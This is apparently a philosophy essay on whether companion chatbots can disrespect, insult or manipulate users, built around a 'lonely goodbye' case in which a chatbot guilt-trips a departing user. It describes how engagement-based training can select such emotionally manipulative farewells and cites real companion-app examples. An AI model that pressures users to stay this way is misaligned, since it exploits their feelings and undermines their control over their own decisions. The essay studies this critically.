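If disrespect were simply a failure to recognise someone's moral status, a chatbot without attitudes could disrespect a user, but so could a cliff. Thomsen's preferred formulation avoids this result. It says that an agent disrespects someone by giving too little weight, when deciding what to do, to reasons that come from her moral status. The shopkeeper who disregards his customer's wish to leave therefore disrespects her, even though he feels no contempt for her. But on this formulation, an agent doesn't disrespect someone merely by seeming to.

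Thomsen also considers the simpler idea that acting against those reasons is disrespectful, whatever goes on in the agent's mind. A chatbot could do that. But Thomsen discusses an objection from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who suspects that disrespect would then explain nothing. We would need to know what someone was owed before we could tell whether an act was disrespectful, and calling it disrespectful would only repeat that they didn't get what they were owed. If we say the lonely goodbye is disrespectful simply because nobody should treat a user that way, we still have to explain why nobody should.

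### Sending a robot to kill

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, also relies on public meaning when he asks whether it is disrespectful to use weapons that choose their own targets. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, what we do to people should express an attitude to them as persons. When a robot selects a target and fires, nobody seems to have decided whether that person should live or die, and the absence of human intention can itself seem profoundly disrespectful.

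Sparrow points out that this way of thinking treats the robot as the killer. Unless machines become moral agents, we could just as well see the robot as a tool of the officer who launches it. The officer doesn't know exactly whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

Sparrow therefore turns to convention. Societies differ over what counts as mutilating a corpse, but he thinks the obligation to treat even an enemy's corpse with respect goes deeper than these differences. Mutilation is wrong because it expresses disrespect for the humanity of the dead, even though it causes them no suffering. He argues that sending a robot to kill someone expresses similar disrespect, because most people already feel strongly that it does. As evidence, he cites an opinion survey that found high levels of hostility to using robots this way.

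People might be hostile to robotic weapons for other reasons, such as fear that they will hit the wrong targets. Purves and Jenkins (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, argue that the attitudes these robots transmit don't really differ from those transmitted by widely accepted weapons. Sparrow had already conceded that the comparison might make people more uneasy about landmines rather than less uneasy about robots.

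Even if Sparrow is wrong about weapons, the example of the corpse suggests that an act can be disrespectful because of its public meaning even if its target is unaware of it, since the dead never notice what anyone does to them. But the convention applies to what people do. A crow that pecks at a soldier's body may damage it as badly as an enemy would, without showing the soldier any disrespect. Sparrow likewise attributes the disrespect to the officer's decision to send the robot. His argument would more naturally support a complaint against a company that leaves certain conversations to a chatbot, such as telling people that a relative has died, than a complaint against the chatbot.

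### Can a chatbot insult someone?

In 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to the chatbot Grok after it generated insulting content about the country's president. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* (Aytekin, 2025) argues that a language model can produce insulting words but can't insult anyone. Aytekin draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking. Aytekin says that to insult someone, a speaker must intend to offend, understand the meaning and social weight of the words, and be conscious, because a genuine insult is tied to feelings such as anger or disdain. Aytekin holds that language models meet none of these conditions.

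The conditions seem too strict when applied to people. A host who tells a guest that he is very well-read for a plumber may mean it as a compliment and feel only good will, but the guest could still call it an insult. The host has some understanding of what he is saying, and he could have realised how it would sound. If that is enough for an insult, the argument that chatbots can't insult people depends mainly on whether chatbots understand what they say. Aytekin argues that they don't because they only continue statistical patterns, but this is less convincing given the evidence that some models represent what their words are about.

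Distinguishing insults from humiliation may help. Hellman observes that a mother can humiliate her teenage daughter by dancing in front of her friends, without wanting to. An old person who loses control of his bladder may find this humiliating even though nobody has done anything to him. So a chatbot's reply could humiliate a user, for example by revealing her mistake to a room full of colleagues, even if neither the chatbot nor her colleagues had insulted her.

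Aytekin accepts that people have reasons to take offence at what chatbots produce. Slurs cause pain whatever their source and reveal prejudices in the training text, and people can use chatbots to harass others on a large scale. But Aytekin concludes that people should direct their offence at human failures and not at the AI. These reasons don't easily apply to the lonely goodbye, which contains no slur and does the user no harm. In the noticed and unnoticed versions, nobody is using the chatbot against her either.

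### Users who fail to respect themselves

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen also deny that chatbots can take part in genuine respect between persons, but they argue that human dignity can suffer anyway, because users who treat a chatbot as a partner in respect fail to respect themselves. Things outside the moral community, such as landslides, can injure people but are usually thought incapable of offending their dignity. But people can offend their own dignity, because they owe themselves respect too.

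The argument relies on the idea that respect between persons is mutual. If you apologise to a friend for leaving early, you accept that she is entitled to expect something of you, and she can accept that you are entitled to expect things of her. A user who apologises to her companion chatbot treats it as entitled to make claims on her, although it can't recognise any claim of hers in return. Van der Rijt and his co-authors give the example of Caligula's horse, which the emperor supposedly planned to make a consul. A senator who bowed to the horse would have lowered himself, but the horse would have done nothing to him.

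This undercuts perception accounts more than it supports them. If chatbots are outside the moral community, they can't disrespect anyone, however their replies come across. A user who resents her companion chatbot, or demands an apology from it, treats it as something that can owe her respect. On this view, that is much the same mistake as staying online because she feels sorry for it. Van der Rijt and his co-authors do agree that appearances matter morally. They say that people readily see chatbots as human, and that chatbots appear to be deliberately designed to encourage this. That could give users a complaint against the designers, but the chatbot still wouldn't have disrespected them.

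The self-respect argument is least convincing for users who know that the system has no mind. An actor who kneels to a stage king doesn't lower himself, and many people who say "please" to a chatbot are only following a habit. The senator's bow is degrading partly because he has to present it as sincere. But a user who cancels dinner with friends, month after month, to spare her AI companion's feelings is doing more than pretending, even if she would say that it has no feelings, because she is putting its supposed claims ahead of her own plans.

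### The lonely goodbye

In the noticed version of the goodbye case, the user recognises the reply as pressure but may not feel disrespected. She could find it touching, funny or merely annoying. On the feeling account, she has a complaint only if she feels slighted, so if two users reacted differently to the same reply, the chatbot may have disrespected only one of them. In the unnoticed version, the user feels no slight, so she has no complaint on this account.

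On the reasonable-user account, the two versions are alike, because the reply is the same and a reasonable user would interpret it the same way in both. But it isn't obvious that she would take offence. People who say they will be lonely without you are usually being affectionate, and in some families a host who lets guests go without protest seems cold. A reasonable user would have better grounds for offence if the chatbot pleaded a third time after she had mentioned an early shift. She might also object to a single plea if she knew that training had favoured replies that kept people talking. But she would then be objecting to what she had learned about the training, not to how the reply seemed.

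The reply's public meaning is also the same whether or not she notices the pressure. Taken literally, the reply means that she matters to the chatbot, which is close to the opposite of what Hellman means by a demeaning message. A defender of the public-meaning account could answer that we should interpret the whole act and not just the words, and that guilt-tripping someone who has said goodbye implies that her decision doesn't settle the matter. But we recognise the words as a guilt trip, rather than just a sad remark, by supposing that the speaker wants her to stay and is playing on her feelings to keep her there. So this answer relies on the attitudes that a perception account was meant to do without.

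Perception accounts suit insults fairly well because insults usually work by coming across as insults. But a manipulator usually has reason to avoid seeming disrespectful, and the more skilful the manipulation, the less the target or anyone else can perceive. If the unnoticed goodbye wrongs the user, the more likely reason is the kind of influence it has on her than that it seems disrespectful.

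## Can a system manipulate without intending to?

The lonely goodbye looks like a guilt trip, a standard example of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of reasons to give her. He could charm her, nag her, exaggerate how she would benefit, or make her feel guilty for preferring her own plan. Most people would call any of these manipulation. But Irving picks his tactic to get something he wants from Tonya. If manipulation always involves someone with an aim like his, then nobody manipulates the user in the noticed and unnoticed versions of the goodbye case, unless the chatbot has aims of its own.

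Guilt trips are often obvious, which counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence, as some philosophers do. That definition would separate the two versions, since one user feels the pressure and the other doesn't. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may know exactly what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once people spotted it, and those who failed to spot it might seem partly to blame.

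### Intending the result but not the manipulation

Marcia Baron thinks manipulators needn't intend to manipulate. They only have to intend to get someone to do something, while showing insufficient concern for that person as an agent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the second condition as recklessness about how one achieves one's aim. Mike seems to meet both conditions. He wants Janice to stay at home, and he doesn't stop to ask whether guilt is a fair way to keep her there. He might be sincerely shocked if she accused him of manipulating her.

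Kate Manne has argued that people can also manipulate others from motives they don't recognise in themselves. Suppose a widower describes every ache and pain to his daughter whenever she mentions moving abroad. He believes he is just keeping her informed, but he never brings up his health when she talks about anything else. The best explanation is that he wants her to stay, and she could reasonably call his behaviour manipulative even if he denied it in good faith. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* takes a similar view. It holds that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people don't have to deliberate about it or fully understand their own intentions.

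These views still require a motive. The widower is unaware of his, but he has one, so his case gives us no reason to think that something without motives could manipulate anyone. Interpretationists may see less of a difference between him and the chatbot, since they would look for the chatbot's motives the way the daughter discovers her father's, by noticing when it pleads and when it doesn't.

Carroll and his co-authors propose a definition of intent that doesn't depend on whether chatbots have minds. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that having intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. One way to test for it is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts, for instance by trying something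 else when pleading fails. A chatbot that went on pleading would look more like one with a fixed habit, even if it had learned to plead in training because pleading kept users talking.

### No concern and too little concern

Even if the chatbot does intend the user to stay, it meets Baron's second condition only if it shows insufficient concern for her as an agent. Having no concern for anyone isn't enough to meet this condition, because concern is insufficient only where some was called for. A dentist who ignores your toothache shows too little concern for you, but a bank manager who ignores it does not. Similarly, a lift door that closes on your hand has no concern for you, but it would be odd to complain that its concern was insufficient.

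The shopkeeper who has only ever thought of his customer as a sale shows insufficient concern for her, because he owes her some. The chatbot may have just as little concern for its user, but this is insufficient only if it owes her concern, and it may not be able to owe anyone anything. Using Baron's condition to show that the chatbot wrongs her would therefore be circular, because we would first have to know that it owed her something.

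Not every standard is a moral duty, however. A bridge can be too weak for lorries without owing the drivers anything, and a companion chatbot could likewise be insufficiently responsive to its users' decisions, given that people rely on it for company. This reading lets a system without a mind meet Baron's second condition, but it treats the lack of concern as a defect. A user could then complain that the chatbot was badly made, which is different from complaining that it mistreated her.

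### Manipulation as a kind of influence

Influence-centred accounts instead define manipulation by the kind of influence exerted, leaving out the influencer's state of mind. In 2014 Barnhill defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest or probably aren't in her self-interest in the present context. A belief can fall short by being false, for example, and an emotion by not fitting the situation. Allen Wood counts influence as manipulative if it gets around or undermines someone's rational decision-making. However, an earlier version of Barnhill's definition, in a workshop draft, did require the influence to be intentional.

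In that draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill tests definitions on pairs of similar cases. Mike manipulates Janice when he makes her feel guilty about a holiday. He wouldn't be manipulating her if she had embezzled money from her employer and he made her feel guilty by telling her to return it. Similarly, baking cookies before showing a house is manipulative, because the smell makes buyers more inclined to make an offer, but a bakery can put fresh cookies by an open window without manipulating anyone. This is probably because the smell gives people a reason to buy a cookie but not a house.

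These comparisons make the lonely goodbye look manipulative. If the chatbot won't be lonely, the user's guilt is misplaced. Staying for twenty minutes did her no harm, but giving in to misplaced guilt typically isn't in people's interests, which is all Barnhill's definition requires. Even if the chatbot would be lonely, the reply might still be manipulative, since Mike's fear for Janice may also be real.

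Influence-centred accounts seem to cover things that manipulate nobody. A homeowner may mistake a streak of mud on a wall for a crack and pay for a survey she doesn't need. The mud has given her a false belief, but it hasn't manipulated her. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a man called Daniel, who has been sober for three months since leaving a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, even though the stranger's face influenced his desires without engaging his reason.

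We could exclude both cases by requiring the influence to be intentional, but that might also exclude the chatbot's goodbye. An influence-centred account needs some other way to distinguish the goodbye from the mud.

### Why the behaviour is there

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Manipulative Machines* that the difference lies in why the influence is there. On their account, a behaviour is manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency helps explain why the behaviour occurs. The mud is on the wall because a car splashed it there, and it would be there whatever the homeowner believed. The stranger's appearance isn't explained by its effect on Daniel either.

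Their Cardiff post, written for a general audience, applies the idea to an imaginary Instagram algorithm. An engineer designs the algorithm to find videos and advertisements that will interest people, measuring interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After training, it shows users extremist videos alongside advertisements for guns. Some users enjoy the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer never foresaw this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The algorithm therefore meets the condition, even though nobody intended this.

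Biologists explain some features of living things in much the same way. Certain orchids resemble female wasps, and male wasps pollinate the flowers while trying to mate with them. The resemblance exists because it attracted earlier wasps, although no orchid intended this. This shows that a feature can exist for the sake of its influence without anyone having chosen it, even if wasps have no rational decision-making to bypass.

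A baby's cry raises a problem for the account. Babies probably cry partly because crying has brought parents to their babies throughout human history, and a cry at night gets a parent out of bed before she has weighed any reasons. Yet we wouldn't normally say that a newborn manipulates its parents. Pepp and her co-authors could reply that the cry doesn't bypass the parent's reason in the relevant sense, since she learns something true and important from it and would want to get up anyway.

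But the reply depends on what counts as bypassing reason, which is hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if it means influencing people without engaging their reasoning at all, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, then few guilt trips qualify. If any non-rational influence is enough, then people who dress up for a job interview are manipulating their interviewers. The new condition excludes accidental influences like the mud, but it wouldn't exclude these people, because they choose their clothes for the impression they will make. We still need to know which deliberate or selected influences are objectionable.

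### Does the ordinary word need to change?

We can understand someone who says that an algorithm is manipulating us in at least three ways. She could be speaking loosely and mean that the people behind it are manipulating us. We understand someone who says that a letter threatened her in this way, since the threat came from whoever wrote it. But this reading doesn't work when the people behind the algorithm had no manipulative intentions.

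She could instead mean it literally. Perhaps manipulation never required intention, and philosophers thought it did because most of their examples involved people. The account by Pepp and her co-authors would then describe what "manipulation" already means.

The other possibility is that the ordinary concept of manipulation does require intention, and that we should replace it with one that helps us deal with machines. Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour changing the concept to make better sense of machine manipulation. The Cardiff post points out that manipulative algorithms threaten people's autonomy and well-being.

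If the goodbye is manipulative in the ordinary sense, users already have grounds to resent it. If it counts as manipulative only because we have widened the concept, those grounds may not apply. A town could classify magpies taking jewellery as theft to simplify its insurance rules, but the magpies still wouldn't have wronged anyone.

### How training for engagement can meet the condition

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a system can learn manipulative behaviour that its designers never intended. It can imitate manipulation in its training data, or training can reward it for results that manipulation helps to produce. Only the second clearly meets the condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose.

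Suppose first that a companion chatbot has only learned to predict text. It produces a lonely goodbye because novels and messages contain many sad farewells, which makes such a reply a likely continuation of the conversation. It would do so even if lonely goodbyes drove users away. People write guilt trips partly because guilt trips work, so their influence may still help explain why the chatbot learned them. But this explanation is indirect, and it is unclear whether it is enough to make the reply manipulative.

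Now suppose the company trains the chatbot further on a score for whether the user keeps talking. At first, half of its farewells are cheerful and half are lonely. Ten per cent of users stay after a cheerful one, and thirty per cent after a lonely one. In a simplified kind of training, each round makes a type of reply more common in proportion to how often it keeps users. After one round, three quarters of the farewells are lonely, and after two, nine tenths are. If cheerful farewells had kept more users, they would have become more common instead. So lonely farewells are common because they keep people from leaving. If they do this by making people feel guilty, the condition is met, even though nobody at the company has read any of the farewells.

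The score is the same whether users stay out of guilt or because they have thought of something else to say, so we would also have to find out how the reply keeps them there. If the chatbot instead learned from people who rated its replies, and they liked the lonely goodbye because they found it touching, that would explain why it became common. Whether it kept users from leaving might have played no part.

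A company's decision to reward engagement doesn't prove that this has happened, either. Carroll and his co-authors say that a system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would increase its reward in training. But it may never learn to act on that incentive, for example because its training is too short or settles on another strategy.

The wording of a reply can't settle whether a system manipulated the user. When De Freitas and colleagues studied farewells from companion apps, two coders sorted the replies into six tactics, such as carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each farewell contained emotional manipulation. This is a reasonable way to find replies that look manipulative, but it doesn't show why the apps produced them. A better way to find out would be to compare a chatbot's farewells before and after engagement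 training, or to train a copy without rewarding it for keeping users and see whether lonely-sounding farewells became as common.

### Klenk on indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation as aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method while disregarding whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing, thinking or feeling it. A salesman may believe you have excellent reasons to buy a car and still manipulate you into buying it, if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it showed you those reasons.

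Even good arguments can be manipulative on this account. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) borrows the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election. She would lie if lies worked better. A chatbot would be in a similar position if it quoted accurate figures about a wind farm only because figures changed people's minds.

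"Aims" and "disregards" sound like words for states of mind, so this version seems to face the same difficulty as Baron's. Klenk also gives a version that refers to functions. On that version, influence is manipulative if its function is to affect people and the purpose of revealing reasons to them doesn't explain the choice of means. A recommender system that plays the next video to keep people watching can meet both conditions without wanting anything. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also discusses software that tests several web page designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. The winning design may include a manipulative trick the site's owner never knew about.

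The functional version avoids the problem about absent concern because it doesn't require the system to fall short of any concern it owed. We only have to ask what explains the method of influence. In the case of the lonely goodbye, if training favoured the reply "I'll be lonely" for keeping users, it would have favoured it whether or not the chatbot was lonely, so the reply isn't there to inform the user of anything. This is a response to the objection that the reply reveals a reason to stay, as it would if a friend said it sincerely.

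Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT couldn't yet tune what they said to goals other than predicting text, and that systems built to influence users were a possible future development. But in 2023 Chai was already using a reward model to select replies that kept people talking, so the functional version applies to existing companion chatbots more readily than Klenk suggested.

The weakness of Klenk's definition is that it applies to so much else. A café that plays gentle music to make customers linger isn't trying to reveal reasons for lingering, and neither is someone who wears perfume on a date. Klenk acknowledges the risk of counting too many AI systems as manipulative, but denies that manipulation is always wrong. Parents often steer small children by whatever method works, since the children can't yet grasp the reasons. This makes the broad definition easier to accept, but it means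 calling the goodbye manipulative in Klenk's sense isn't yet a criticism of it.

### What would users choose if they knew more?

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) considers only how a statement affects people's choices. Tarsney wants a standard that developers and regulators could apply without deciding whether chatbots have beliefs or intentions. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, for instance, is dangerous regardless of its internal states.

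On this account, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning after she had been given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think about it. We compare the option she would have chosen without the statement with the one it tends to make her choose. The statement is manipulative if, under those conditions, she would consider the second option worse for her actual circumstances.

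The conditions are only semi-ideal because she doesn't have to know everything or reason well. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think. A test based on perfectly rational choices would require someone to decide which choices those were. It might also allow a chatbot to exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get people to the gym. Tarsney doesn't want developers to make such decisions for users.

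In the goodbye case, the user would have logged off if the chatbot had simply said goodbye. So we should ask whether she would think staying was worse if she knew how companion chatbots work and had time to reflect. She had nothing else to do and enjoyed the conversation, so she may well not mind. If she doesn't, the reply wasn't manipulative with respect to her choice. If she had needed to get up early, the same reply from the same chatbot probably would have been manipulative.

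This result seems wrong as an account of manipulation. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by flirtatiously asking whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill calls this manipulation, even though it is good for the patient. But the patient might well endorse taking the medicine after reading the research and thinking it over, in which case the nurse's remark would not be manipulative under Tarsney's test. The test can also be too strict, since a chatbot that truthfully describes a chocolate cake might tempt a user into a choice she would disapprove of on reflection.

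Tarsney could answer that the definition is meant to protect people from AI systems, so it can be stricter than the standards we apply to each other. Tarsney also prefers to focus on outcomes because people often make good decisions without deliberating, such as by taking a trustworthy person's advice. This is a reasonable basis for regulation. But a user may object to how the chatbot kept her there even if she doesn't regret staying, just as you can object to a friend's guilt trip even if you enjoyed the party.

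### The goodbye case under each definition

Under each definition, the noticed and unnoticed versions get the same result if the reply affects both users in the same way, so the table combines them. The Klenk row uses the functional version.

| Definition | Noticed and unnoticed | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Baron | Only if the chatbot intends her to stay and shows less concern than is called for | Yes, by the staff |
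| Barnhill and Wood | Yes, if misplaced guilt undermines her decision | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pepp and colleagues | Yes, if the reply is there partly because it keeps users by bypassing their reason | Yes, if it works that way |
| Klenk | Yes, if its function is to keep users and not to reveal reasons | Yes |
| Tarsney | Only if she would think staying was worse, given information and time | The same |

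The planned version is a useful test of the definitions because the staff chose the goodbye for its effect on people who wanted to leave. A definition is probably incomplete if it implies that the goodbye wasn't manipulative just because the user had a free evening. Tarsney's definition may therefore be a better guide to which chatbots we should restrict than to what manipulation is.

The verdicts on the noticed version also depend on whether the user stays because of the tug she feels or because she has decided that twenty minutes won't matter. In the second case the reply hasn't undermined her decision, so Barnhill's and Wood's definitions wouldn't imply that she was manipulated. The reply could still be manipulative on Pepp and her co-authors' account, which depends on how the reply tends to influence people. Klenk and *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* both distinguish manipulative behaviour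 from successful manipulation. For example, a con artist's letter is manipulative even if the recipient isn't fooled.

### Manipulation and wronging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what manipulation is from that of when and why it is immoral. Answering the first doesn't automatically answer the second. The nurse manipulates her patient on Barnhill's view, but it is debatable whether she wrongs him. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong, apart from any other bad effects. According to Gibert, most philosophers think they can answer this in non-moral terms, without referring to some other wrong the manipulation involves.

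In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way. On this account, technology can manipulate people by making injustice possible. If this is right, a manipulated user has suffered an injustice by definition. But we would have to identify the injustice before we could tell that she had been manipulated, and we might find that the company committed it rather than the system.

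When a person manipulates someone, the manipulator's attitudes often explain why it is wrong. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. For example, she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Amélie means well, and the results are mostly pleasant, but the people she manipulates could fairly complain if they found out. The paper suggests that manipulative acts show a morally misguided attitude, roughly that of seeing other people as playthings.

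Pepp and her co-authors remove intention from the definition of manipulation, so the chatbot's lonely goodbye can count as manipulation alongside Irving's guilt trip. But if Irving wrongs Tonya because of his attitude toward her, the chatbot's reply could meet the definition and still lack what made his conduct wrong, since a chatbot may not see anyone as a plaything. Anyone who thinks the reply wrongs the user needs an explanation that doesn't depend on the chatbot's attitudes, such as that the reply takes away some of her control over her own decision.

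## Does a machine's manipulation violate autonomy if no one disrespects the user?

Premise (1) of the argument is that harmless influence wrongs people only by showing disrespect. This is false if a chatbot can wrong a user by taking away some of her control over her own decisions, which philosophers call her autonomy, even though nobody disrespects her. But philosophers use "autonomy" in at least two senses, and a system without attitudes may be able to threaten a user's autonomy in only one of them.

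### Self-government and independence

Some philosophers think of autonomy as *self-government*, which means acting on reasons and desires that one would endorse on reflection. Harry Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One is content to have it, while the other hates it and wishes it would stop moving him. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires. A user is free to leave her companion chatbot because she can close the app. But she may lack self-government if she stays out of guilt that she would disown on reflection.

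Someone can lack self-government without anyone else being involved. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would lack it even on a desert island where the drug grew wild. As Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Joseph Raz thinks that autonomous people need certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and *independence*, which is the absence of coercion and manipulation. Independence does involve other people, because coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's. If a landslide closes the only road out of a village, you have to stay the night, just as you would if a neighbour had blocked the road to keep you there for a party. Your options are the same in both cases, but only the neighbour interferes with your independence.

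People can also lose independence while still governing themselves well. *Constructing the Inner Citadel* describes parents who keep secretly buying their adolescent child's clothes, car and other things before she can choose them. She can still examine her tastes and identify with them. Her parents violate her autonomy by treating her as if she couldn't do this adequately herself.

A chatbot can damage a user's self-government just as a person can. If misplaced guilt keeps her online, it affects her decision in the same way whether a person or a chatbot caused it. But if the chatbot has no will of its own, it can undermine her independence only by subjecting her to the will of the people who made it.

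Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* offers a way to judge how far an influence subjects you to a foreign will. On this account, someone's will is foreign to you if you would reject his intention to influence you in the way he does, if you knew about it. A hypnotist you hire to help you stop smoking doesn't subject you to a foreign will, even though hypnosis doesn't work by giving you reasons. How far you are subject to a foreign will depends on how strongly you would reject the intention, how much more likely the influence makes the intended act, and how specific the intention is. For example, someone who gets you to stay in your room controls you more than someone who gets you to stay in the country, because his intention is more specific.

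In the planned version of the goodbye case, the staff had a quite specific intention, so a user who would object to it is to some extent subject to their will. In the noticed and unnoticed versions, the company may have wanted users to talk for longer, but it had no particular reply or moment in mind, so its control over the user is weaker.

Independence is still a poor basis for denying premise (1). Garnett treats freedom from foreign wills as part of a good life, not directly as a right or as the absence of a moral wrong. According to Burra, Raz thinks coercion is wrong partly because it can insult people by treating them as if they weren't autonomous. If manipulation is wrong for the same reason, the wrong is a form of disrespect. A chatbot without attitudes is therefore more likely to wrong a user by damaging her self-government than by violating her independence.

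### Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum on online manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known argument that online manipulation threatens autonomy. It divides autonomy into two conditions. *Competency* means being able to think through a choice, form an intention and act on it. *Authenticity* means being able to endorse one's values and goals as one's own. On this account, people don't have to reflect on every choice to be autonomous, as long as they could in principle endorse what moves them.

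On their view, manipulation can make people pursue ends they haven't chosen or act for reasons that aren't their own. A countdown clock on a shopping site hurries customers into buying an item before they ask whether they want it. A psychiatrist who showed advertisements to people with suspected depression, at the times of day when they were thought to feel worst, would be exploiting a more personal weakness. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the lonely goodbye, when drivers try to leave Uber's app, it plays on their wish to reach an earnings goal by reminding them how close they are.

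Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful even when it is entirely benevolent. If a bad habit you had fought all your life suddenly disappeared, you would be glad, but you might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed you. Someone who secretly gets you to eat well and exercise makes you healthier but also makes you "opaque" to yourself. Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit could sometimes justify the manipulation.

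Their definition of manipulation requires the influence to be intentional and hidden, but a person could lose sight of her own reasons for acting without anyone intending it. The user in the unnoticed version thinks she stayed because she felt like chatting, and she would be just as mistaken if a person had planned the reply. On this view, the noticed version is less troubling because someone who recognises an influence can take it into account when she decides.

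This argument is difficult to use against premise (1), which concerns influence that does no harm, because Susser and colleagues count the loss of autonomy itself as a harm. If they are right, the goodbye case was not harmless. But showing that the user was harmed wouldn't show that she was wronged.

### Drugs, fatigue and chance

Many things impair self-government without wronging anyone. The user might have stayed online for the same twenty minutes because a cold remedy had made her too drowsy to stop, or because a song on the radio had reminded her of her mother and made her want company. She might later disown the influence that kept her there, but she would have no complaint against the remedy or the song. If the chatbot has no more of a mind than they do, it is hard to see why she would have one against the chatbot.

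One reply is that manipulation is more persistent than natural causes. Garnett discusses the philosopher Gideon Yaffe's suggestion that manipulators reduce our freedom more because they adjust what they do to get the outcome they want. If tiredness is keeping the user online, coffee may solve the problem, but a manipulator whose first tactic fails might try another. A chatbot could persist in this way without a will, for instance if training had made it ask a question whenever pleading failed.

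This difference between a chatbot and a cold remedy gives users a reason to be more wary of chatbots. However, persistence doesn't turn an impairment into a wrong. The rabies virus makes infected animals more likely to bite, which spreads the virus, and natural selection has favoured strains that do this well. Nobody thinks the virus wrongs an infected dog or the person the dog bites.

### A right against interference with one's mind

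Another reply is that people have rights over their own minds, much as they have rights over their bodies. Keeling and Burr apply this kind of idea to software in *Digital Manipulation and Mental Integrity*. They accept that software may lack intentions, which rules out most explanations of why manipulation, coercion and deception are wrong. They propose that software influences people wrongly when it undermines their *mental integrity*, which roughly means that it targets certain preconditions for authentic decisions.

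The limit to preconditions matters because almost everything anyone says to you affects your mind. One lonely goodbye on a free evening probably leaves the user as able to make authentic decisions as before. A companion that spent months teaching her to distrust her own judgement would be more likely to undermine her mental integrity, even if each remark seemed kind.

The comparison with bodies makes this reply promising. Suppose a patient refuses to give a blood sample, but someone wrongly records that she agreed. Relying on that record, a doctor takes a small sample while she sleeps. He is careful and respectful, and she comes to no harm. He has still done something to her that she had a right to refuse, and it would make sense for him to apologise. If he has wronged her, premise (1) is false.

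But a mosquito that took the same amount of blood wouldn't infringe any right. The patient's right is a claim against other people, who have a duty not to take her blood without permission. The doctor breached that duty without knowing it, but a mosquito has no duties. So a right over one's mind can explain how someone is wronged without being disrespected, but only if whatever wrongs them can have duties.

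This changes the question from whether the chatbot has any regard for the user to whether it can owe her anything. The doctor can have a duty to his patient without feeling anything about her, so a chatbot might not need contempt or good will to have a duty either. But it would need to be able to treat the user's refusal as a reason to stop. If she tells her companion never to ask her to stay and it obeys, that is some evidence that it can, although a phone also stops ringing when she switches on "do not disturb". It would be better evidence if the chatbot understood that her refusal also ruled out other ways of getting her to stay, such as a sad poem or a cliffhanger just as she was leaving.

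### Releasing something that impairs people's judgement

The objection from drugs and fatigue doesn't show that people do nothing wrong when they release something that predictably impairs self-government. Someone who released mosquitoes in a hospital ward would wrong the patients, and a manufacturer that knew its cold remedy caused drowsiness and left this off the label would wrong its customers, even though neither the mosquitoes nor the remedy would wrong anyone.

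*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) develops a view of this kind for social media. In the main example, Alice spends an evening looking at photos of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with staying at home. The site then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two for a band she only vaguely likes. An algorithm chose this sequence because similar users had clicked on such advertisements after seeing such photos. If a friend had happened to message her then to suggest the same concert, her decision might have been no more rational, but he wouldn't have done anything wrong.

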